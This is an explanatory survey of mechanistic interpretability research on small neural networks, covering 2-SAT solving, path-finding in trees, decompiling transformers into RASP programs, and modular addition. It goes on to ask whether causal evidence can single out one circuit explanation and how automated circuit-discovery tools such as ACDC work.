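In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-block transformer to decide whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula joins ten clauses with AND, and each clause joins two variables or negated variables with OR, a form of the problem called 2-SAT. The variables are drawn from a set of five. A shorter example, (x0 OR x1) AND (x1 OR NOT x2), is satisfiable because setting x1 to true makes both clauses true. The network classified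 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

The first block works as a parser. In each clause, the second variable attends mainly to itself and the first variable, so its position holds the whole clause. Palumbo and colleagues calculated from the weights that most of the attention stays within the clause for every possible formula. The exception is the first clause, where the rest of the attention goes to an opening bracket that carries no information. The second block reads from these ten positions, one per clause.

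The decision takes place in the second block's MLP. Only 34 of its 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 push it toward "satisfiable". The rest of the block pushes by a nearly constant amount toward "unsatisfiable", so the network answers "satisfiable" only if some of the 34 neurons are active enough to outweigh it. Each of these neurons responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. Together they cover all 2^5 = 32 assignments of the five variables, so the network in effect fills in a truth table and checks whether any entry is true.

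A neuron can test whether an assignment satisfies a formula by giving a large negative weight to every clause that the assignment makes false. If the formula contains any such clause, the neuron stays at zero. Palumbo and colleagues show that their transformer's second block could implement this test, but don't establish that its weights follow this exact scheme.

There is a much faster method for 2-SAT than trying every assignment. The clause "a OR b" means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, setting it to true forces it to be false and setting it to false forces it to be true. Following these implications takes time proportional to the length of the formula, while the number of assignments doubles with each added variable. But a network has to follow chains of implications step by step, whereas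 it can try all 32 assignments in parallel within one layer.

To describe the neurons more precisely, Palumbo and colleagues fitted a decision tree with at most four leaves to each one. Each split tests whether the formula is true under a given assignment, and each leaf predicts whether the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. Half of the 34 trees reduce to a single assignment, and one is an OR of two. The other 16 include exceptions. For example, neuron 29 should be active if the formula is true under FTTFF (the values of x0 to x4 in order) but false under both FFFFT and TTTTT. The trees are surrogates for single neurons, so they don't show that a neuron applies the splits one after another. A simpler description omits the exceptions and describes each neuron as an OR of one to three assignments.

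### What the axioms demand

Palumbo and colleagues propose four axioms for judging a description of a network. They divide the network and the description into the same stages and define translations from activations to symbols and back. Two axioms require the symbols read from the network at each stage to match those the description computes, both when the description runs from the start and when each of its stages receives the network's own earlier state. The other two require the output to stay the same when the description replaces one stage of the network or all the stages up to that point.

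The axioms allow a small error rate. The table gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for each of the 2-SAT network's error rates, with the description running from the start.

| Stage and description | Internal states differ | Output changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| First block, list of clauses | no case in the test set | 4.2% |
| 34 neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
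| 34 neurons, ORs of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simpler description predicts the neurons less accurately than the trees do, but it predicts the network's answer better. Its ORs include all 32 assignments, so it answers "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable. It disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong, and any other correct method for 2-SAT would predict the network's answer equally well. The trees miss some satisfiable formulas, because no tree predicts activity when the only solution is TFTFF or TTTFT.

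The replacement test is also weak evidence for what individual neurons do. Palumbo and colleagues set each neuron that should be active to 2, well above the cutoff of 0.5, and one such neuron is usually enough to produce the answer "satisfiable". Shuffling the assignments among the neurons would therefore give almost the same result. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons with the trees changed the output on 24.9% of formulas, and replacing them with the ORs changed it on 13.5%.

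The better evidence for enumeration is that the trees correctly predicted the states of all 34 neurons on about 82% of formulas. However, half of the test formulas are unsatisfiable, and for those the trees predict that every neuron stays off. If all the errors fall on the satisfiable half, the trees get at least one neuron wrong on about 36% of it. For direct evidence, an experimenter could collect formulas with exactly one solution and switch off the neurons that respond to it. If the model enumerates solutions, its answer should change to "unsatisfiable" for those formulas and stay the same for formulas with other solutions.

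Running the description from the start matters because errors can accumulate. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the parsed clauses with random ones, the error of the whole chain rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, even though the later stages' errors didn't change when each stage was tested separately.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

The 2-SAT network has only two sequential steps, parsing and then evaluation, because its second block evaluates all the assignments at once. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found a longer sequence of steps in a network that finds paths in trees. The input lists the 15 edges of a random 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal leaf and the root, and the network has to output the path from the root to the goal. The network has six layers with one attention head each, and it produced the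 whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

This tree is part of the input and is not a decision tree, but finding the path still takes a series of discrete choices. The network works backward from the goal because every node has only one parent, whereas going down from the root would mean choosing between children without knowing which one leads to the goal.

Suppose a tree has the edges 0→4, 4→2, 4→9 and 9→7, and the root is 0 and the goal is 7. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of the 7 in "9→7" also holds the 9. It also copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction. In the second layer, the attention head at the final position attends to the edge that ends in 7 and copies its start, 9. The third layer attends to the edge that ends in 9 and copies 4, and the fourth attends to the edge that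 ends in 4 and copies 0. The final position now holds the whole path, and the network outputs 4, the node after the root.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, so the trained network nests its tests over several layers. The first layer only prepares the edges, so six layers allow at most five steps up the tree.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the account with causal scrubbing, which replaces an internal value with one from another input that should mean the same thing. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that place. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance after these replacements. But a head with no influence on the output would also pass this test. An interchange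 intervention, using a tree with a different node in that place, would rule that out.

For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It does this at tokens that carry no useful information, such as commas, or whose information it has already copied elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. If the final position holds the path from B to the goal and a register token holds the path from A to B, the network can join them. When the researchers replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree, predictions didn't change for distances of up to four edges, barely changed at five, and changed substantially beyond that, as expected under this account.

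The last two layers add a shortcut that involves no search. Their heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each attended edge raises the score of the node it starts from and lowers the score of the node it leads to. A leaf has no outgoing edges, so its score falls, while for most other nodes the two effects roughly cancel. The current node's children are an exception. Their scores aren't lowered, because the heads skip the edges that lead to them, and a child's score rises if it has children of its own. The network therefore favors children that aren't leaves. This is often right when the goal is far away, because a path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes and only five remain for side branches.

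The network thus follows an exact procedure on paths short enough for its number of layers and partly guesses on longer ones. Causal scrubbing also showed that the deduction-head account fails for the last two layers on long paths, because replacing those layers' outputs made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upward.

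Later work suggests that this procedure is specific to the task. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that finds shortest paths using distances between learned representations of edges, and contrasts this method with the layer-by-layer climb. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out that trees hardly require search, since they contain at most one path between two nodes. It studies depth-first search in general graphs, where the network must backtrack when a route fails. A model can also get around the depth limit by writing out its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines this for single-layer transformers, which must trace the path from goal to root and then reverse it.

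### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The analyses of 2-SAT and path-finding each took a lot of manual work on a single network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. RASP is a programming language, introduced by Weiss and colleagues in 2021, whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. "Select" scores each pair of positions, as queries and keys do. "Aggregate" takes an average weighted by these scores. Elementwise operations change each position's values separately, like an MLP. Earlier researchers had compiled RASP programs into transformers, whereas Huang and colleagues translate transformers trained in the usual way into RASP programs.

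They first translate the transformer exactly into a program. Each token's initial vector is the sum of one part for the token and another for its position, so a query-key score in the first layer is the sum of four terms (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position). Each term becomes a "select" line, whose numbers form a human-readable table with tokens or positions as its rows and columns. The head's output separates into a mixture of tokens and a mixture of positions, which become new variables for the next layer.

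The translation is exact only if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's list of numbers. It also produces very long programs. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and every pair of variables needs its own line for each head. A one-layer network becomes a program with 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one with 16,201,616 lines.

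The second step removes as many lines as possible. A training procedure learns which connections it can replace with constants while keeping the output close to the original. It works first on large groups of lines, so it never writes out the full program. Where possible, the method then replaces the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "the same token" or "the previous position". Huang and colleagues count a program as recovered if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, at every position that counts toward the training objective. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrank to three lines.

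The networks learned from inputs of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested them on inputs of up to 150. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program recovered? | How the program works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 99.7% | yes | averages the tokens and picks the largest share |
| Sorting numbers | 100.0% | yes | looks up the smallest number above the current one |
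| Copying a list without repeats | 99.1% | yes | finds where the current token occurred and outputs the next one |
| Brackets nested up to four deep | 98.3% | yes | compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets |
| Strings without three zeros in a row | 100.0% | no | |
| Parity | 63.2% | no | |
| Copying a list with repeats | 0.0% | no | |
| Binary addition | 0.0% | no | |

The bracket program comes closest to a decision tree. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four brackets are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the string if none is. These conditions are oblique splits on the bracket counts. The network has only averages, not counts, but the start-of-string token occurs exactly once, so the network can use that token's share of the string as a unit for counting brackets.

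A ReLU network can compute parity from the number of ones in a string, but the fraction of ones is less useful. In a 150-bit string, changing a 0 to a 1 raises that fraction by only 1/150 but must reverse the answer. This may be why the transformer did poorly on long strings.

Huang and colleagues started from a conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. Their results support a link between generalization and such programs. They recovered programs for the eight algorithmic tasks, out of 11, on which at least one network generalized, and for none of the other three. They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Networks generalized on 14 of these languages, and the method recovered programs for nine of the 14. It recovered none for the three languages on which no network generalized.

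The five exceptions show that a failed recovery doesn't mean the network has no discrete procedure. These networks were almost perfect on long inputs, but the method failed because no linear operation could replace layer normalization. Some networks that failed on long inputs seem to be complicated even on the short inputs they handle correctly. Huang and colleagues repeated the recovery on short inputs only, for six networks with at least 99.4% accuracy on them. It worked for three and failed for three.

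These programs are better evidence of the network's procedure than a surrogate fitted to its outputs, because they start from the network's own weights. But simplifying them involves refitting some of the MLPs and judging the result by its outputs, which could introduce steps that the network doesn't use. The library covered 34% of the "select" operations and 19% of the MLP operations, so a person has to interpret the rest.

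### Modular addition with waves

Modular addition is as discrete as the tasks above. With a modulus of 113, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this and found that it uses neither a lookup table nor a carry rule.

The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its sine and cosine. Rotating by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. The wraparound then takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the same point. For each possible answer c, the network computes

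score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b - c)/113),

where the sum runs over the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer makes every cosine equal to 1 and scores 5.

A single frequency would not separate the candidate answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, because eight steps make almost exactly one full turn. The cosines at the other four frequencies add only about 0.4, so that answer's total score is about 1.4.

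Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and found a second one, the pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock has to multiply sines and cosines to get the angle of a + b, while the pizza adds the two points on the circle as vectors. The vector sum points halfway between the two numbers, so doubling its angle gives the angle of a + b. The vector sum is shorter when the numbers are farther apart on the circle, so a pizza network's confidence depends on the difference between a and b.

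*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of nearly evenly spaced numbers, about 8 apart for frequency 14, and together the frequencies narrow it to a single number. Described this way, the procedure looks more like a combination of discrete tests, but each test gives a graded result rather than a yes or no.

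Palumbo and colleagues applied their axioms to Nanda and colleagues' network. The description matched the network on every test input when they treated two internal states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the sines and cosines of the sum to one decimal place, the description was wrong on every input. The network's intermediate values therefore have the right effect on later steps but are not exactly the values in the formula.

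The wave solution also appears in other networks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in recurrent networks, which read their input one token at a time, and shows by intervening on the weights that accuracy depends on the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses it in networks without attention. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the analysis to multiplication, which can be turned into addition of exponents by writing the numbers as powers of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

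### What decides whether the procedure is discrete

The table lists what might determine the kind of procedure a network learns, and whether anyone has varied it while keeping the rest fixed.

| Factor | Varied on its own? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | partly, by Huang and colleagues, who kept the best network for each task | programs for 17 of 28 tasks |
| Random starting weights | yes, by Huang and colleagues, with ten networks for each of eight tasks | programs for one to ten of the ten |
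| Learning rule | yes, on modular addition | waves every time |
| Architecture | only across separate studies of modular addition | waves in three kinds of network |
| Depth | not separately from other settings | unclear |
| Training distribution | not in these studies | unknown |

The task appears to matter most. An axis-aligned tree for addition modulo 113 needs a separate leaf for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs, because changing either number changes the answer. A representation using five frequencies is far more compact. A tree would need only one split if it could test whether a + b is at least 113 and subtract 113 when it is. But these networks receive each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 57 is larger than 56, so they have no sum to compare with a threshold. Training the same architecture on the same additions, first with symbols and then with numerical values,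 would show how much the input format contributes to the wave solution.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules, which determine how training adjusts the weights, on addition modulo 31. One way to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm is to measure how much the correct answer's score varies when the difference between the two numbers is fixed. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 on this measure for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in the 2026 paper all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, regardless of the learning rule and starting weights, so changing the rule did not move them away from the clock algorithm.

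Starting weights can matter more on other tasks. For each task, Huang and colleagues examined ten networks that differed only in their starting weights. They recovered a program from all ten networks for sorting, seven for copying without repeats and one for counting from one number to another. Pruning the ten networks for finding the most frequent symbol left seven different sets of connections but gave only one distinct program, so the same procedure can be carried out by different parts of a network. These repeats also weaken the link between yielding a program and generalizing to long inputs. Three networks yielded no program even though they copied long lists in which only pairs of neighboring tokens were unique, and two networks for another task yielded programs but failed on long inputs.

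The effect of depth is harder to judge. Huang and colleagues found that a two-layer network and a four-layer network could both reverse long lists, while another two-layer network failed completely. These networks also differed in the number of heads, the width or the learning rate. Brinkmann and colleagues' account predicts that networks with four and eight layers will climb three and seven edges, respectively, before they start to depend on register tokens, but they tested the account only at six layers.

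The training distribution may explain both the enumeration and the guessing. Brinkmann and colleagues' network could rely on its shortcut because long paths in small trees have few side branches. Trees with many branches along the path would make the shortcut useless, and might force the network to join partial paths more reliably. For 2-SAT, the obvious test is to add variables. Nine variables have 512 possible assignments, as many as the MLP has neurons, and 12 have 4,096. If a network of the same size still solved formulas with 12 variables, it would have to share neurons among assignments, as the networks trained on ANDs did, or find something closer to the efficient method.

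## Whether the evidence can single out one decision procedure

Palumbo and colleagues could only compare the two descriptions they had thought of for the neurons in their 2-SAT network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, then counted how many met the criteria researchers use. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria, which almost never happened in their networks.

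### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an algorithm, here a set of logic gates, together with each gate's location in the network. Researchers can look for either the algorithm or the locations first.

One strategy is to find the circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran each subnetwork without the rest of the network and kept those that gave the right answer on every input. They then chose a threshold for each neuron to turn its activation into 0 or 1, and looked for a logic gate that matched the result. An interpretation is valid if each gate, applied to the binary values of the neurons before it, gives the binary value of its own neuron.

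The other strategy starts from a formula and searches for neurons that could hold the formula's intermediate results. It scores each assignment of results to neurons, called a mapping, by its IIA. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 100%.

The first network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, and each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or about 45,500 in total. Méloux and colleagues tried the other strategy with only two formulas for XOR. They found perfect mappings for both formulas, 159 in total, even counting only the minimal ones.

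They then trained many networks on various gates. As the width of the hidden layers rose from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. The interpretation counts are also too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

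Imperfect training doesn't explain the result. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of matching formulas only modestly. Adding noise to the inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the total number of interpretations. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the counts fell as the number of gates trained at once rose from one to four, with no significant change after that.

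### Two interpretations of the same neurons

In another XOR network of the same shape, one circuit had 24 valid interpretations. Two of them assign different gates to a pair of neurons, P and Q, in the first hidden layer. In one, P is NAND (true unless both inputs are on) and Q is NOR (true only if both are off); in the other, the gates are swapped.

| Inputs on | Activation of P | Activation of Q | P as NAND, Q as NOR | P as NOR, Q as NAND | XOR |
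|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | above 0.321 | above 0.693 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| one | -0.003 to 0.321 | 0.230 to 0.693 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| both | below -0.003 | below 0.230 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each neuron has three levels of activation, so its threshold can go in two places. Both interpretations then use the same rule, in which the output is "yes" when NAND is true and NOR is false, and both give the correct output on every input.

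We could distinguish the two interpretations by running the circuit with both inputs off but giving P the value it takes when one input is on. If P is NAND, its value is still 1 and the answer stays 0. If P is NOR, its value drops to 0 while Q stays at 1, so the answer becomes 1. The circuit can give only one of these answers, so at least one interpretation is wrong. Both pass the circuit-first strategy's checks because those checks cover only the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

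Some of the other 22 interpretations differ from these only in how they treat a combination of values that no ordinary input produces but a swap can. This is consistent with the counts from Méloux and colleagues, who found an average of about 107,000 interpretations but only 10 perfect mappings, spread over about three formulas, in networks with three neurons per layer. The two strategies count different things, so swaps may account for only part of the gap.

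Another description, that P and Q each track how many inputs are on, covers both interpretations. The search allowed only yes/no values, so it could not find this description.

### Testing the argument's premises

The argument against uniqueness has three premises: researchers accept explanations that meet these criteria, conflicting explanations of one network meet them, and the same is true of larger networks.

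Méloux and colleagues' criteria are broadly those of the field. Researchers judge circuits by how well they reproduce the full network's output, and algorithms by IIA. The rule for valid interpretations is the paper's own formal substitute for human judgment, and may well be stricter than common practice, which often relies on the inputs that activate a component most. But careful studies combine criteria. For example, the axioms from the 2-SAT study also require the output to stay the same when the description replaces part of the network. XOR is also easy to explain in several ways, because its four inputs allow only 16 ordered pairs for swaps.

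The premise that the explanations conflict is weaker. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. But a network can hold two copies of a result, and then both locations are correct unless someone claims that one is the only copy. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Their totals therefore overstate the number of real disagreements, although the two interpretations of P and Q do disagree. A more informative count would include only explanations that predict different results for at least one intervention.

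It is hard to judge from tiny networks alone whether their results apply to large ones. Widening the networks increased the number of explanations and training them on more tasks reduced it, and a language model is both far wider and trained on far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last part, with two hidden layers of three neurons, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to the intact first part gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so a large network can have many valid circuits because a small part of it does.

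Two papers provide more direct evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that multiple circuits persist in Pythia, a family of language models built for research, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The problem therefore doesn't disappear with scale, but its severity depends on the input.

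Even if one network has a unique circuit for a task, another network might perform the same task with a different one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all computed parity with 100% accuracy. In each, it looked for the smallest set of units that carried the parity, meaning that swapping their values had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen, and four units in the remaining network.

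### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues connect this to a dispute about swaps. Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can work by activating a dormant pathway, which the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use the resulting explanation to predict and control the network.

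This reply holds only for uses where the rival explanations make the same predictions. Either interpretation of P and Q predicts the XOR network's answers, but the two predict different effects from editing P, so someone who wants to edit it needs to know which one is right. The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* finds that structurally different circuits compute identical functions, so the choice between them may not matter much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

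Another reply is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest making fuller use of causal abstraction, the theory that Geiger and colleagues developed partly to prevent "just-so" stories about networks. An explanation would then have to account for every state of the network and give causal reasons for excluding any component. This should rule out many circuits that work on their own but leave out neurons that matter in the full network.

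Researchers can also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as Vilas and colleagues propose in a framework modelled on cognitive neuroscience. Choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation was not enough for Méloux and colleagues to single one out.

### Mappings that can make any algorithm fit

Stricter causal abstraction depends on which alignment maps a researcher may use to look for variables inside the network. An alignment map converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the researcher swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back. If the map leaves the activations unchanged, the variables must occupy separate neurons. If it rotates them, the variables can lie along directions that mix neurons. The definition also permits complicated nonlinear maps.

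Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. A map with perfect IIA exists under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Every layer's activations identify the input uniquely.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
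- The network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map itself can carry out the algorithm. Since the activations identify the input, the map can calculate the variable from them and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the later layers give the required output. A perfect score then shows what the map can compute but little about the network.

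The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, first on the pair-matching task that Geiger and colleagues used. One candidate algorithm starts by comparing the two objects in each pair. With rotations, IIA for this algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers and exceeded 80% even in untrained networks. The non-linear maps failed for another algorithm, which starts by copying the first object. They scored about 50% on new swaps, probably because they were too small to separate activations that lie very close together.

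Another experiment tested a tree with one split in Pythia models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The tree outputs B if the names follow the pattern ABAB and A if they follow ABBA. With non-linear maps, this tree had perfect IIA in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training.

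When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, they could no longer fit the tree to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored fairly high. Swaps on unfamiliar inputs and comparisons with an untrained network can therefore detect at least some cases where the logic comes from the map rather than the network.

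Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use a known formula, which is close to what a test for trees requires. The rule was (a AND b) OR (b AND c), which equals b AND (a OR c), where each letter stands for whether a pair of objects matches. One network had to store the two ANDs as intermediate results, and the other had to store b and (a OR c). The table gives the approximate IIA in the second hidden layer.

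| Network trained to store | Map | IIA for the two ANDs | IIA for b and (a OR c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two ANDs | none or rotation | 100% | 75% |
| b and (a OR c) | none or rotation | 65% | 100% |
| either | non-linear | close to 100% | close to 100% |

Swaps can distinguish the two formulas, even though they are logically equivalent, because the networks store different intermediate results. Suppose a, b and c are all false. In the network that stores (a AND b) and (b AND c), changing either stored value to true turns the answer to "yes". In the network that stores b and (a OR c), changing only one of them leaves the answer at "no", because both have to be true.

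Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, and using rotations if there is reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. This avoids the extreme result but still doesn't give a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found many perfect mappings using plain sets of neurons.

### When two interpretations count as the same

If several interpretations fit one network, checking whether two networks work alike may be easier than identifying the procedure each one uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In the approximate version, every implementation of each interpretation must lie within a small distance of some implementation of the other.

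Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by sampling. They make variants of a model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its procedure intact. They then check whether each variant's activations are closer to those of the original model or the second model. Two sets of activations are closer if a linear transformation converts one into the other with less error. If the two models share an interpretation, each should be closer to the variant about half the time, and the score is 1. If the original model is always closer, the score is 0. If it is closer in 95 of 100 comparisons, the score is 0.1.

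They tested the score on a task with known answers, checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and produced 100 transformers from each. Pairs of transformers from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting transformer averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two procedures are.

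They also compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the name-completion task. The average score was 0.13 for pairs from different families, 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in training data and some architectural details, which could lower the score even if both used the same procedure. The two networks that Sutter and colleagues trained on equivalent formulas would make a cleaner test.

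The method still needs a circuit to determine which components are safe to change, and that circuit may not be unique. The definition also depends on which mappings the researcher allows. The two interpretations of P and Q use the same formula, so they count as equivalent if the gates can be in either neuron. This equivalence is enough for comparing procedures but not for editing P.

### Which differences between trees are only notation

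The rule "if x1 then x2, else x3" can be written as a tree that tests x1 first or as a larger tree that tests x2 first. Many swaps can't distinguish the two. If a swap changes everything the network has stored about x1, some ordinary input also produces the resulting combination of test results, and every correct tree gives the same answer for that input. Such a swap can show that the network uses x1 as a separate test, but not where x1 belongs in the tree.

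The trees do differ in which inputs share a leaf. In the tree rooted at x1, a single "yes" leaf covers the inputs (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which reach different leaves in the tree rooted at x2. Removing ReLU(x3 - x1) from network A causes errors on exactly these two inputs, so A's parts match the leaves of the tree rooted at x1.

The order of the tests on a single path through a decision tree may be only notation. A tree for "x1 AND x2" can start with either input, but ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) adds both at once, so neither test comes first. The order is a property of the network if, for example, the part that tests x2 is inactive whenever x1 is 0. Checking for this inactivity can reveal an order that the network's outputs do not.

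The table assumes that the experimenter has already found the relevant parts, using a restricted map.

| Difference between two candidate trees | Can an intervention detect it? |
|---|---|
| One asks "is x1 on?" and the other "is x1 off?", with the branches exchanged | No, this is only notation |
| The tests on a path come in a different order, but the network evaluates them all at once | No |
| The tests on a path come in a different order, and the network skips tests it doesn't need | Yes, by changing one result and seeing whether the part for the next test becomes active |
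| The leaves cover different sets of inputs | Yes, by removing the part for one leaf |
| The trees reuse different intermediate results, such as "x1 or x3" | Yes, by swapping the stored result |

An experimenter could repeat Méloux and colleagues' enumeration on this rule and group the candidate trees and formulas that predict the same outcome for every swap and removal. If only one group remained in each trained network, the evidence would identify the procedure, though not the notation for writing it. If several remained, they would have to differ in where they place the parts or which parts they include, and the experimenter could look for another intervention to distinguish them.

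## Finding the parts of a decision procedure automatically

Researchers can use interventions to choose between candidate trees only after finding the parts to intervene on. Méloux and colleagues could list every subnetwork because their networks had only a few neurons per layer, but a network with 1,000 connections has 2^1000 subnetworks. Three families of tools avoid listing them all. Circuit discovery deletes connections that aren't needed to produce the output, parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces, and modularity measures search for groups within the weights. Barez and colleagues point to earlier work from the 1990s that extracted finite state automata (procedures with a fixed list of discrete states) from recurrent networks.

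### Deleting connections until the answer changes

A circuit-discovery tool takes a network, a set of inputs that show the behaviour of interest, and a limit on how far the output may change. Later tools followed the design of ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC starts at the output and works back toward the input, one connection at a time. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a second input that lacks the behaviour and measures how much the output changes on average. If the change stays below the limit, it deletes the connection. The connections that remain are the circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small must name a later year than the one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

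Network A, which outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) + ReLU(x3 - x1), has six connections: two into each neuron and one from each neuron to the output. If the tool runs on all eight inputs and uses zero as the replacement value, deleting any connection causes an error, so the tool returns the whole network. Smaller sets of inputs give smaller circuits.

| Inputs in the data set | Neurons in the circuit |
|---|---|
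| all eight | both |
| the four with x1 = 1 | ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) |
| the four with x1 = 0 | ReLU(x3 - x1) |
| only (1, 0, 0) | none |

No single input activates both neurons, but the circuit for the full data set includes both branches without showing that they are alternatives. Averaging can also lose a branch. If only 2% of the inputs have x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, deleting ReLU(x3 - x1) raises the average error by 0.02. A tool with a limit of 0.05 would delete it, and an auditor looking for rarely used branches would miss it. Running the tool on each input separately and grouping the inputs that give the same circuit avoids both problems, but takes much more computation.

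The replacement value matters here as well. On the input (1, 1, 0), the second neuron is off. If the tool replaces its value with the one from (0, 0, 1), the output rises from 1 to 2. The answer therefore depends on the neuron being off, and the tool keeps it in the circuit. If the tool uses the value from (0, 1, 0) instead, the output doesn't change and the tool removes the neuron.

ACDC needs a separate run for every connection it tests. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

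effect ≈ (new value - old value) × slope of the output with respect to that value.

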